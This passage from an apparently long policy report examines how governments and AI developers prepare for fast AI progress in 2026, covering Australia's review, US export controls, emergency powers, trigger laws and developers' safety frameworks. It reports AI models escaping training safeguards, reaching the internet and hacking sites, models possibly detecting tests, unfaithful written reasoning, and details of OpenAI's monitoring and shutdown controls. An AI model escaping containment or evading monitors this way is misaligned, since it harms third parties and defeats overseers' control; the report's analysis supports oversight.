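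Burnham has potential allies in the group of heads of state who issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, in September 2026. The statement does not bind any company or country, but it shows which leaders publicly support controlling frontier AI models.

### Australia's review

Australia has examined its own failings most closely, because an OpenAI model got around its safeguards during training and hacked a government website that held health statistics. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that in late September the government responded by ordering departments to urgently review the security of their outdated systems. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) then examined how officials had handled the incident.

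PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found that Australia had well-tested procedures for malicious cyber attacks, but that they were not designed for an incident like this one. Because technical staff were unsure whether the incident was really new, officials across government did not consider its implications for policy and regulation early on. The review also judged OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate, both in how long it took and how the company made it.

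This finding is useful to other countries because the failure was ordinary. The agencies seem to have treated the break-in as a technical problem, as OpenAI's staff did when they first saw their agents on the internet. A government could partly correct this by requiring agencies to report any incident caused by an AI agent to a senior official, even if it doesn't look serious.

The review made 18 recommendations, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government accepted them all. They are cautiously worded. One asks the government to "consider" making AI companies report safety problems within a fixed time, including misbehaving models and cyber incidents involving agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this recommendation creates no reporting rule and has no start date. The government could fulfill it by considering the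 idea and then rejecting it.

In the review, PM&C also expects AI to change the likelihood and severity of many kinds of emergency besides cyber attacks, so it wants every agency that leads on a type of disaster to reassess its plans. This avoids the narrowness that weakened Britain's influenza plans, but the agencies will need to be told which future AI models to plan for.

PM&C also wants Australia to gain leverage over AI companies by exchanging staff with them and encouraging them to do research in Australia. Officials would learn about new models earlier, which matters because the country has to rely on foreign developers. But a government that has courted a company may be slower to act against it. The European officials in RAND's FlowGPT exercise had this difficulty.

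### The United States

The American government has more influence over frontier AI than any of these countries, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American. So far it has mostly chosen not to compel them. The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary, so nobody faces a legal penalty for breaking it.

On 4 October President Donald Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Its 120-day deadline falls on about 1 February 2027. The United States therefore has a named leader and a date within the twelve months, which is more than Britain's taskforce has made public. An intelligence chief is a sensible choice for learning what foreign governments are building, but the job does not normally include keeping hospitals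 and power stations running, so other agencies would have to handle much of the response to an emergency.

Trump's view of the danger has changed several times. In September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). By early November he did not "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the US far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

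Competition with China is the administration's main reason, but an adviser, David Sacks, has offered another. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments and outside testing in November, Sacks accused the company of "regulatory capture", or trying to shape the rules to suit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026).

Both objections have some merit against rules that slow American developers or that only the largest companies can afford to follow, but they are much weaker as reasons not to prepare. Drills, an agreed chain of command and backup systems for hospitals do not slow any developer down or let any AI company profit at its rivals' expense. The United States could therefore do most of what RAND's players asked for without changing its position on regulation.

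The same position makes the Manchester Compact harder to achieve. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and independent checks on developers would mean little if American companies did not have to accept them. A voluntary version might be possible, since the White House has already agreed to one voluntary accord, but it would leave Burnham with principles that the most important companies could abandon when they became inconvenient.

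### China and the European Union

China relies on a general emergency system that it can apply to AI. Its Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and threats to public security. The law makes local governments responsible for emergencies in their own areas, and higher levels take over when an emergency is too large or crosses local boundaries. A national emergency plan issued in early 2025 added AI security to the risks officials should guard against.

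This arrangement settles who is in charge before a crisis starts, which is an advantage over countries that would have to decide during one. But it was designed for emergencies with a clear location, such as floods, and an AI model that copies itself between data centres may be in several provinces at once, or abroad. The system also grades most emergencies by how much harm they do and how far they spread. It can speed up the response to an AI disaster, but officials will not be prompted to prepare by a grade based on harm when next year's models are likely to be more dangerous.

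The European Union comes closest to having a trigger. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will, so this duty can begin before the model is finished. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

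The threshold measures computing power, though, not what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount of computing, so a future model could be dangerous and still fall below the threshold. Some models above it may be fairly harmless. A code of practice that accompanies the Act partly makes up for this. Under the code, developers define levels of risk and estimate when their models will pass the next one. Those estimates could be very useful to planners because developers know the most about unreleased models. But the code is voluntary, and the Act regulates developers without preparing hospitals, benefits offices or other public services for an attack.

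European officials sometimes talk about short timelines for reasons other than safety. An EU envoy warned that Europe had only 12 to 18 months to catch up in AI, according to a headline in The Straits Times. A government that believes this may want to spend the next year speeding up adoption, which would give it more systems to defend.

### Why Britain has no trigger

Britain has the testers to set a trigger based on AI capability, which would be more useful than one based on computing power. AISI's primer discusses what evidence would help governments track automated AI research. The cabinet committee could, for example, agree to meet within two days if any company reported that AI was leading more than half of its research. Anthropic's figure was 26% in August, so a company might reach that threshold soon.

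A company could easily avoid a trigger of that kind, because it decides what counts as leading the work and, if it knew the threshold, could choose a definition that kept it just below. AISI's own tests are harder to manipulate, but they too become less reliable if a model detects signs that it is being tested. A sensible trigger would probably combine the company's figures with AISI's results, and add a visit from outside assessors if the two conflicted.

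Ministers may also have political reasons to avoid setting a trigger. It can force them to act at a time they did not choose, and people will notice if they ignore it. The committee could reduce that risk by starting with a modest response, such as a meeting and a review of each department's plans. A false alarm would then take up an afternoon or two of ministers' time and require some work from officials.

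## Which government tools can work within a year

A cabinet committee can meet two days after a warning, but its options then depend mostly on the powers ministers already hold. The table shows how long some past measures took. The starting points differ, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| Measure | Counted from | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| US order that took two Anthropic models offline, 2026 | Letter to the company | Hours |
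| UK Coronavirus Act, 2020 | Bill's introduction | 6 days |
| US duty to report large AI training runs, 2023–24 | President's order | About 3 months |
| Treaty on notifying nuclear accidents, 1986 | Chernobyl accident | 6 months |
| Creation of AISI, 2023 | Announcement of a taskforce | About 6 months |
| California's AI safety law, SB 53 | Bill's introduction | About 12 months |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Announcement in July 2024 | Over 28 months, and not yet law |
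| EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | Commission's proposal | 51 months |
| UK Building Safety Act, 2022 | Grenfell Tower fire | Nearly 5 years |

The two fastest measures relied on earlier work. American officials already had a procedure for sending the order to Anthropic. British officials saved weeks by adapting a bill they had drafted for an influenza pandemic a few years before Covid-19.

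Governments agreed on the nuclear treaty quickly because it only required them to warn each other about accidents that might spread radiation across borders. A disaster does not guarantee speed, though. The new building safety law came years after the Grenfell fire.

### A letter that switched off two models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

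The department used an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence before exporting certain items. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Officials had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

A tester, reportedly Amazon, had found a way round Fable's safeguards, and the two sides disagreed about how dangerous this was. David Sacks said that it could make a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

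On 26 June the department let some trusted partners, including organisations that defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos again. These defenders had gone two weeks without one of their best tools. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

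This is the clearest evidence that a government can stop a frontier model within a day, but the legal basis was weak. The rules define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use another controlled item, and the department did not name such an item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that officials had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or code, as controlled technology.

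Using a model over the internet also probably does not count as an export. The department said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software does not, and users of Fable see its answers but never its weights. The department could argue that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by asking it enough questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States already exempts the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

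Finally, the department cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, to justify a ban on foreigners everywhere.

No court had to settle these legal questions in June. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later. A legally doubtful power can therefore work during a short crisis if the company obeys. Next time, a company that expected to win in court might refuse, or ask a judge to suspend the order. Congress could remove one of the doubts by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The House of Representatives passed it in January.

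Even a secure version of this power would leave gaps. Export rules exempt software that is already widely available, so they would probably not cover an open-weight model after its release. They also do not stop a company's American employees from training a more dangerous model internally.

Sanctions law is an alternative, and the Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the main sanctions statute bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

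### Emergency powers in Britain and America

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers much broader emergency powers. They can make regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, including banning an activity or taking over property. The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or, through war or terrorism, national security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption to health services, energy, money or communications.

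Suppose AI agents are attacking hospitals from a data centre in Slough. Ministers could probably make regulations ordering its operator to shut down the computers involved. They would have to believe that the need was urgent, that existing laws might be too slow or too weak, and that the order was proportionate. The last condition could be hard to meet if other hospitals relied on the same data centre. Parliament would have to approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them, and they would lapse after 30 days unless ministers made new ones.

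The Act is much less useful against a model that has not yet caused harm. Ministers can use it only if an emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen. A worrying test result at AISI might not be enough, particularly if the danger depended on what criminals did several months later. The Act also does not let British ministers give orders to a developer in California. They could restrict its service in Britain, but that would not stop copies of its model from running abroad.

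Ministers did not use these powers even during Covid-19, so nobody knows how courts would treat a novel use of them. Government lawyers could reduce the uncertainty now by drafting regulations for two or three AI emergencies, which would take a few weeks and cost very little.

The American Defense Production Act of 1950 is mainly a law for getting things made. It lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers' and direct scarce materials, services and facilities to national defence. It also lets officials demand information from industry. In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an order that used this power to make AI developers report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

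The Act can probably get the government information about a frontier model, and it could secure computers for defenders. It is poorly suited to stopping a model. A president might order a cloud company to give all its spare computing to defence work, leaving none for a dangerous AI developer, but a judge could see this as misusing a law meant to support production. Most of the Act's powers also lapse unless Congress renews them.

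Within days, governments can also set up a crisis cell (a small team with the authority to bring departments together) and an agreed list of contacts at AI companies, cloud companies and foreign governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) credits the White House with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. RAND's players wanted something very similar. A hotline is cheap, but the people answering it need to understand the call and know whom to alert.

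### What governments can finish in months

Officials can agree on access and testing with a company much faster than legislators can require them. On 2 June, Trump issued an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation on new frontier models. By 26 June, according to Mayer Brown, a second developer had shown the government its next models and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners. But the company called the arrangement a "short-term step", and it could presumably have refused.

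Incident reporting can also begin by agreement, but whether it gives any warning depends on its terms. In June, Anthropic proposed a law requiring developers to report serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in ten days after it began, so it would have met this deadline anyway. If the duty had also covered unauthorised internet access during a test, officials would have received a report by 10 June, a month before the break-in. A government should therefore settle which near misses count before it debates the deadline.

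Governments can also act quickly through procurement. A department can require incident reports or outside testing in its next contract without a new law. This works only on companies that want government business, and officials can abuse it. Rozenshtein calls the Pentagon's attempt earlier in 2026 to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" legally dubious, and the company was still fighting it in court in June.

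Hiring takes longer than most crisis plans allow. In 2023, American federal agencies took about 100 days on average to fill a job, and AI specialists can earn far more elsewhere. A government that needs these specialists within a few months should probably borrow them from universities and companies, under conflict-of-interest rules, while it recruits permanent staff.

Getting new money often takes longer than hiring people. The next federal budget year starts on 1 October 2027. If CAISI got more money in that budget and then took 100 days to recruit, its new staff would start in January 2028. Congress can vote extra money sooner, and a government can set money aside in advance. The United States already has a small fund like this for cyber attacks. The Secretary of Homeland Security can draw on it after declaring a "significant incident", even if the incident is only about to happen. Each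 declaration ends after 120 days unless the secretary renews it. A similar fund for AI could pay for emergency testing, computing and outside experts.

A task force can work fast if it has a clear product to deliver. Britain set up its Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020, and the first patient received a vaccine that December, but the taskforce had money and companies ready to sell it vaccines. For AI, "every department can keep paying people for two weeks with its websites offline" is close to a clear product, and an exercise could test it, whereas "prepare for AI" is too vague to deliver.

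### Plans to control the pace

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Several groups have proposed ways to slow AI development enough for institutions to keep up, an approach they call pacing.

On 28 July 2026, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. It had 1,134 signatories at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later more than 1,300. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted governments to have the option of slowing down, a more modest request than an immediate slowdown.

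In September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter asking AI companies to act sooner by negotiating a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify, alongside new laws. Companies could sign such an agreement faster than Congress could pass a bill, though competition law might make them wary of agreeing to slow down together.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, objects that pacing is a vague term and that the employees gave little evidence for their claims. But it thinks the risks justify preparation, partly because a frightened public might otherwise demand crude measures such as a ban on new data centres. Under its version of pacing, officials would identify the kinds of automated research most likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety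 research or new uses for existing AI. Overall progress could still be faster than it is today.

The institute recommends 23 preparatory measures. To qualify, a measure must:

- target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little, or have other benefits, if automated research never becomes dangerous
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
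- avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

The 23 measures have very different lead times. The White House could settle which agency does what within weeks, and CAISI could write guidelines for managing rapid capability gains within months. Building a "fully verifiable" data centre, where outsiders could check what the computers were doing, would probably take more than a year, as would supplying the extra electricity the institute wants for AI.

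The institute also wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year. The threshold rule gives a rough test of whether this is worth it. Sentinel's 14% forecast for a cyber attack costing more than $15 billion implies an expected loss of at least $2.1 billion, so CAISI's budget would pay for itself if its work prevented 4% of such a loss each year. Some of that loss would fall on other countries, so the United States would have to prevent a larger share of its own, but 4% is low enough to leave some room for that.

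Amodei's plan of 30 November goes further. It has five parts, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises:

1. Developers assess the risks whenever a frontier model begins training or internal use, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, examine the models and can block a release or a training run.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with an employee's access, as bank supervisors do.
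4. Developers wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
5. The government blocks models that reach a set level of capability without matching safety and security.

Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days. OpenAI released three models between July and November, so the wait is roughly as long as the gap between releases. It would delay progress by less than its full length, because researchers could keep working with the older model. Testers would have two or three months with the new model before it changed the research they were trying to assess.

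Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI's leaders published their own plan on the same day, calling for shared limits on AI capability that rise as companies prove their safeguards. But Parekh points out that they named no role for government and no means of enforcement.

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture rests on the cost of compliance. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote the argument that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but companies making many small custom models cannot. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up adapting a small model for accountants should escape them. The objection would be strong if the rules covered every AI company. As they stand, it has more force for a company just behind the leaders, which might reach the threshold with a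 tenth of their revenue.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei published the plan. Investors evidently did not expect the plan to ruin the company. That is consistent with Sacks's charge but far from proof of it.

In June Sacks defended an order that took two models away from every customer on a Friday evening, yet in September he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". A government willing to issue such an order already regulates frontier AI. Written rules with a published test and a right of appeal would protect companies better than a secret letter.

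The other dispute is over state laws. A draft bill from a House Republican and a House Democrat would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The expiry date might not help much, because Lifland and colleagues expect AI to overtake human researchers before the three years would end.

A law that blocks state rules can also take effect long before the federal system that replaces them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found this problem in an OpenAI proposal. The company had specified the limits on state law in much more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the proposal depended on, most of which did not exist yet. Amodei would let states go further than federal law in most areas, which avoids the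 gap but may leave companies with several sets of rules.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) argues that the list would cover models people already use. An overly broad ban would take tools from defenders as well as attackers, as the June order did. The bill would also need Trump's signature, and the new department would need staff before it could enforce anything.

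Congress has so far passed none of these proposals. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws. Democrats take control of both houses in January, which makes Congress more likely to pass a bill but doesn't make the president more likely to sign it.

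### A law that waits for its trigger

Legislators can save time in an emergency by drafting laws beforehand, though they would still have to pass them during the crisis. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, published in November 2025, the Center for a New American Security recommends contingency plans that would let the government act quickly if a risk appears. It also recommends that officials plan how to make testing and information-sharing compulsory if voluntary arrangements prove inadequate.

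A trigger law saves more time because legislators pass it in advance and its main duties take effect only after a stated event. Legislators can also let officials update the technical details, as the EU's AI Act does by letting the Commission change the computing threshold for general-purpose models without a new Act. This power is useful when a test goes out of date in five months, but it also lets officials extend a law to companies that legislators never meant to cover. A sensible compromise would let officials change the test but not the duties that follow from it.

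Here is how an American trigger law might work, using Amodei's 90-day wait. The details are invented.

The law requires every frontier developer to admit outside assessors straight away. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks. At the four-month doubling time in the British ministers' letter, the length of task a model can finish grows by about 55% in that time. If the assessors arrived only after a warning, their findings would be out of date, so they are already inside the company when a warning comes and report every month.

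The trigger is a finding that a company's models are improving at least three times as fast as they were before October 2025, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval above two. METR's main estimate for Anthropic, 1.9, would not have set it off. METR's other methods gave quite different figures, so the law has to name the method beforehand. Otherwise, a company could argue for whichever method gave the lowest figure.

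CAISI's director certifies the finding. This is better than leaving it to the president or the commerce secretary, who may have a quarrel with the company. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and the secretary could pressure its director. The law therefore also requires a published summary of the evidence and the agreement of two of three outside experts whom Congress has approved in advance.

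The process would then run as follows:

- Day 1: the assessors report that the company has crossed the threshold.
- Day 4: the director and the experts issue the certificate. The company may no longer use its new model to build the next one, but it can still sell its existing models and do safety work.
- Day 11: the company's time to appeal runs out. Judges with security clearance hear the case, because much of the evidence is secret.
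- Day 32: the judges must have decided.
- Day 94: the certificate expires, unless new evidence justifies another.

The wait continues during an appeal, since otherwise every company would appeal to gain time. A wrong certificate could delay a company by four weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that even a six-week delay is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Four weeks is a serious penalty for a mistake, so the threshold should be fairly high.

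A company might also hide its best model from the assessors. To discourage this, the law lets the director issue a certificate without a finding if a company refuses access. The law can do little about a company that successfully deceives the assessors, except punish it later and protect employees who report the deception.

The whole law ends after three years, which is long enough for companies to build their plans around it.

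A trigger law saves time only after it has passed. If Congress took a year to pass this one, it would come into force in December 2027, by which time some forecasters think AI may be able to replace human researchers. In the meantime, the companies could agree to the same terms by contract. A contract is easier to get out of than a law, but it would give the assessors a year of practice before anyone had to rely on them.

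### Whether slow measures are worth starting

Some campaigners think governments and their advisers should give up on measures that take a long time to work. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) argues that superintelligence could arrive around early 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. If the leading company has not learned to control it by then, Jurkovic argues, avoiding catastrophe may require a pause or much slower development within 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic also thinks most people working on AI safety outside technical research are pursuing plans that will not produce results in time.

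Jurkovic sees three routes that might work within a year. Campaigners could persuade the companies to slow down without waiting for government. They could press California to pass a law or its governor to issue an order. Or, if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in happens within six months, they could press Congress or Trump to respond with a slowdown.

On 8 December a California state senator introduced SB 27, a test of the second route. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who have advised on the bill, support it in *Analyzing SB 27*. From 1 April 2027 the bill would limit the share of their computing that the largest developers could use for frontier research. It would also make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. It covers only companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year, which answers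 much of Sacks's complaint about small firms.

The date is ambitious, since SB 53, which mostly required developers to produce safety plans and reports, took about a year. California's laws normally take effect the following January unless two-thirds of each house votes to treat them as urgent, so the bill's supporters would probably need that majority by the end of March.

The third route depends on somebody having a bill ready. After a severe incident, legislators may be willing to vote for strong measures for only a few weeks, and they will probably use whatever text is available. That is a reason to draft a bill now, even for people who think Congress will do nothing before an incident.

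The strongest argument against working only on fast measures is that Jurkovic's own forecast moved by two years in nine months. In February 2026, a note added to an earlier post, *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, gave the end of 2029 as the median date for AGI and called Jurkovic's predictions for 2025 "a bit too bullish". By 17 November the median was back to around the end of 2027, mainly because of METR's report. If a government had started setting up a regulator in February, the project would have looked useful then and pointless by November, and it could look useful again by the summer if the forecast changes again.

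Suppose a fast measure prevents 10 units of harm whenever the dangerous period comes. A new regulator takes two years to build, so it prevents nothing if the danger comes in 2027, but 40 units if it comes later. The regulator prevents more harm on average unless the chance of danger in 2027 is above 75%. If the chance is one in three, as the science ministry assumed earlier, the regulator prevents about 27 units on average, compared with 10 for the fast measure.

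The numbers are invented, and Jurkovic could fairly reply that a catastrophe in 2027 would be much worse than one after governments have had time to prepare. If the fast measure prevented 30 units in 2027 instead of 10, the regulator would be the better choice only when the chance of early danger was below 50%. But the calculation shows that a high chance of early danger is not enough to rule out slow measures.

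In most governments, lawyers can draft emergency regulations while a testing body recruits, because the two tasks use different people. The proposed AGI Preparedness Report for the European Union is slower work, but it would still fit within a year. It could list the powers that European governments already have and how long each takes to use, though it would not create new ones.

The two kinds of work conflict most over AI specialists, who are scarce and needed for both. The government should probably assign them first to measuring how fast AI research is speeding up. Jurkovic wants these measurements as groundwork for a pause, while the Institute for Progress and CNAS want a stronger CAISI whether or not a pause follows. Lawmakers would also need the measurements to set the threshold for a trigger law.

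## What companies have done, and surveys of their readiness

An AI company can stop its own training run within a day, without waiting for a law or a contract, so developers' plans for future models matter a great deal. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI. Other companies have no say in what next year's models can do and have to prepare for whatever the developers release.

### How a safety framework looks ahead

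A safety framework is a developer's set of if-then commitments about models it has not built yet. The developer lists dangerous capabilities, the tests for them and the safeguards each capability requires, and includes a safety margin because safeguards take time to build.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

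Deciding how far below a dangerous capability level an alert should go off is harder than choosing the level itself. Under its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every three months of further training and whenever the effective computing power behind them grew sixfold. A test would raise an alert if a model might reach a dangerous level before the next test. Suppose models become dangerous once they can complete tasks of a certain length, and the length they can manage doubles every four months. That length then grows by about 70% in the three months between tests, so the alert has to go off at about 60% of the dangerous length. If the safeguard takes nine months to build, a year can pass between the last test that raised no alert and the finished safeguard, so the alert has to go off at an eighth of the dangerous length.

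| Developer | Threshold | Early warning | What must be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High and Critical | Acts when tests cannot rule a level out | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
| Anthropic | Capability levels, which it found hard to test | A separate early-warning threshold for automated research | What it has promised to do alone (it recommends more for the whole industry) |
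| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | "Critical capability levels" | Regular tests, with an alert set below each level | A reviewed safety argument before release and, for automated research, before large-scale internal use |

Anthropic's margin may already have run out, since METR thought it plausible that the company's models had crossed the early-warning threshold by mid-July.

Each company also judges its own compliance. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, with a board committee overseeing them. European law now requires frontier developers to have such a framework. To comply with it and a similar Californian law, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May. It mainly covers models the company has released, and covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets round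 human oversight. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was internal, so the framework would have covered it only under that exception.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI planned ahead for the lower cyber security threshold, High. Its models' success rate in hacking contests rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*. In December, OpenAI announced that it was planning as though new models could reach High. It released the first model that it treated as High about two months later, in February 2026.

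Six months later, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the next threshold, Critical. It published the announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), on 7 August, the day after it reached this conclusion. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also voluntarily informed the White House.

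OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how experts tested Astra on a well-protected web browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in the browser and combined them so that opening a single file let it run commands on the computer. In the operating system, it turned an ordinary user's access into full control. It also scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

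The framework worked in one important respect, since OpenAI noticed the threshold before release and delayed the model. But the safeguards were not ready. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had "specified" the safeguards and security standards it would need, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). On 7 August it listed stricter controls and paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet them. That may satisfy the promise, because OpenAI only had to specify the safeguards, which is quicker than building them. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still waiting for secure systems.

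Some experts suspected in July that OpenAI had passed its limit before Astra, with the models that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI rated one of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, only as High.

OpenAI decided on 1 September that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, 25 days after its first warning. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting through at least once in eight attempts. OpenAI has other defences, including filters and account monitoring, so the real chance should be lower. It also restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first.

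### From two-week pauses to a 35-second stop

OpenAI interrupted its work several times between July and October. On 20 July, it reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had paused staff access to a model built for long tasks. The model had failed in new ways that the tests before its internal release had missed.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with a route to the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

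OpenAI also changed how it monitors models in training. It had focused on the jobs it considered riskiest, so some jobs that used tools lacked that monitoring. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Simple detectors check each piece of text as the model produces it and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the monitored models.

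The system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. Staff must then pause the job unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An hour would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, but the new rule would not help if staff dismissed an alarm as confidently as they did in June. The monitors also rely partly on the reasoning that models write out. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that this reasoning does not always reflect the models' real aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to lie in their written reasoning.

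A month later, a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. Ideally, the document would be a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence like those airlines and nuclear plants use. OpenAI still regards that standard as an aspiration.

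OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the controls that followed. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*. The automatic stop is probably the most valuable change, because it does not depend on an engineer recognising an emergency.

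OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of deciding to do so, using a system it describes in *Control Room*. If the system fails, the models stop too. But the 35 seconds don't include the time taken to decide, and the delay before the Hugging Face break-in was in making that decision.

### Anthropic's call for a way to slow down

Before any of these pauses, Anthropic had argued for preparing a slowdown. Its 4 June post, "When AI Builds Itself", discussed the possibility that AI systems would soon design their own successors. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the company's view that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. When the post appeared, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, up from a few per cent before early 2025.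 Anthropic wrote that recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable, but could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

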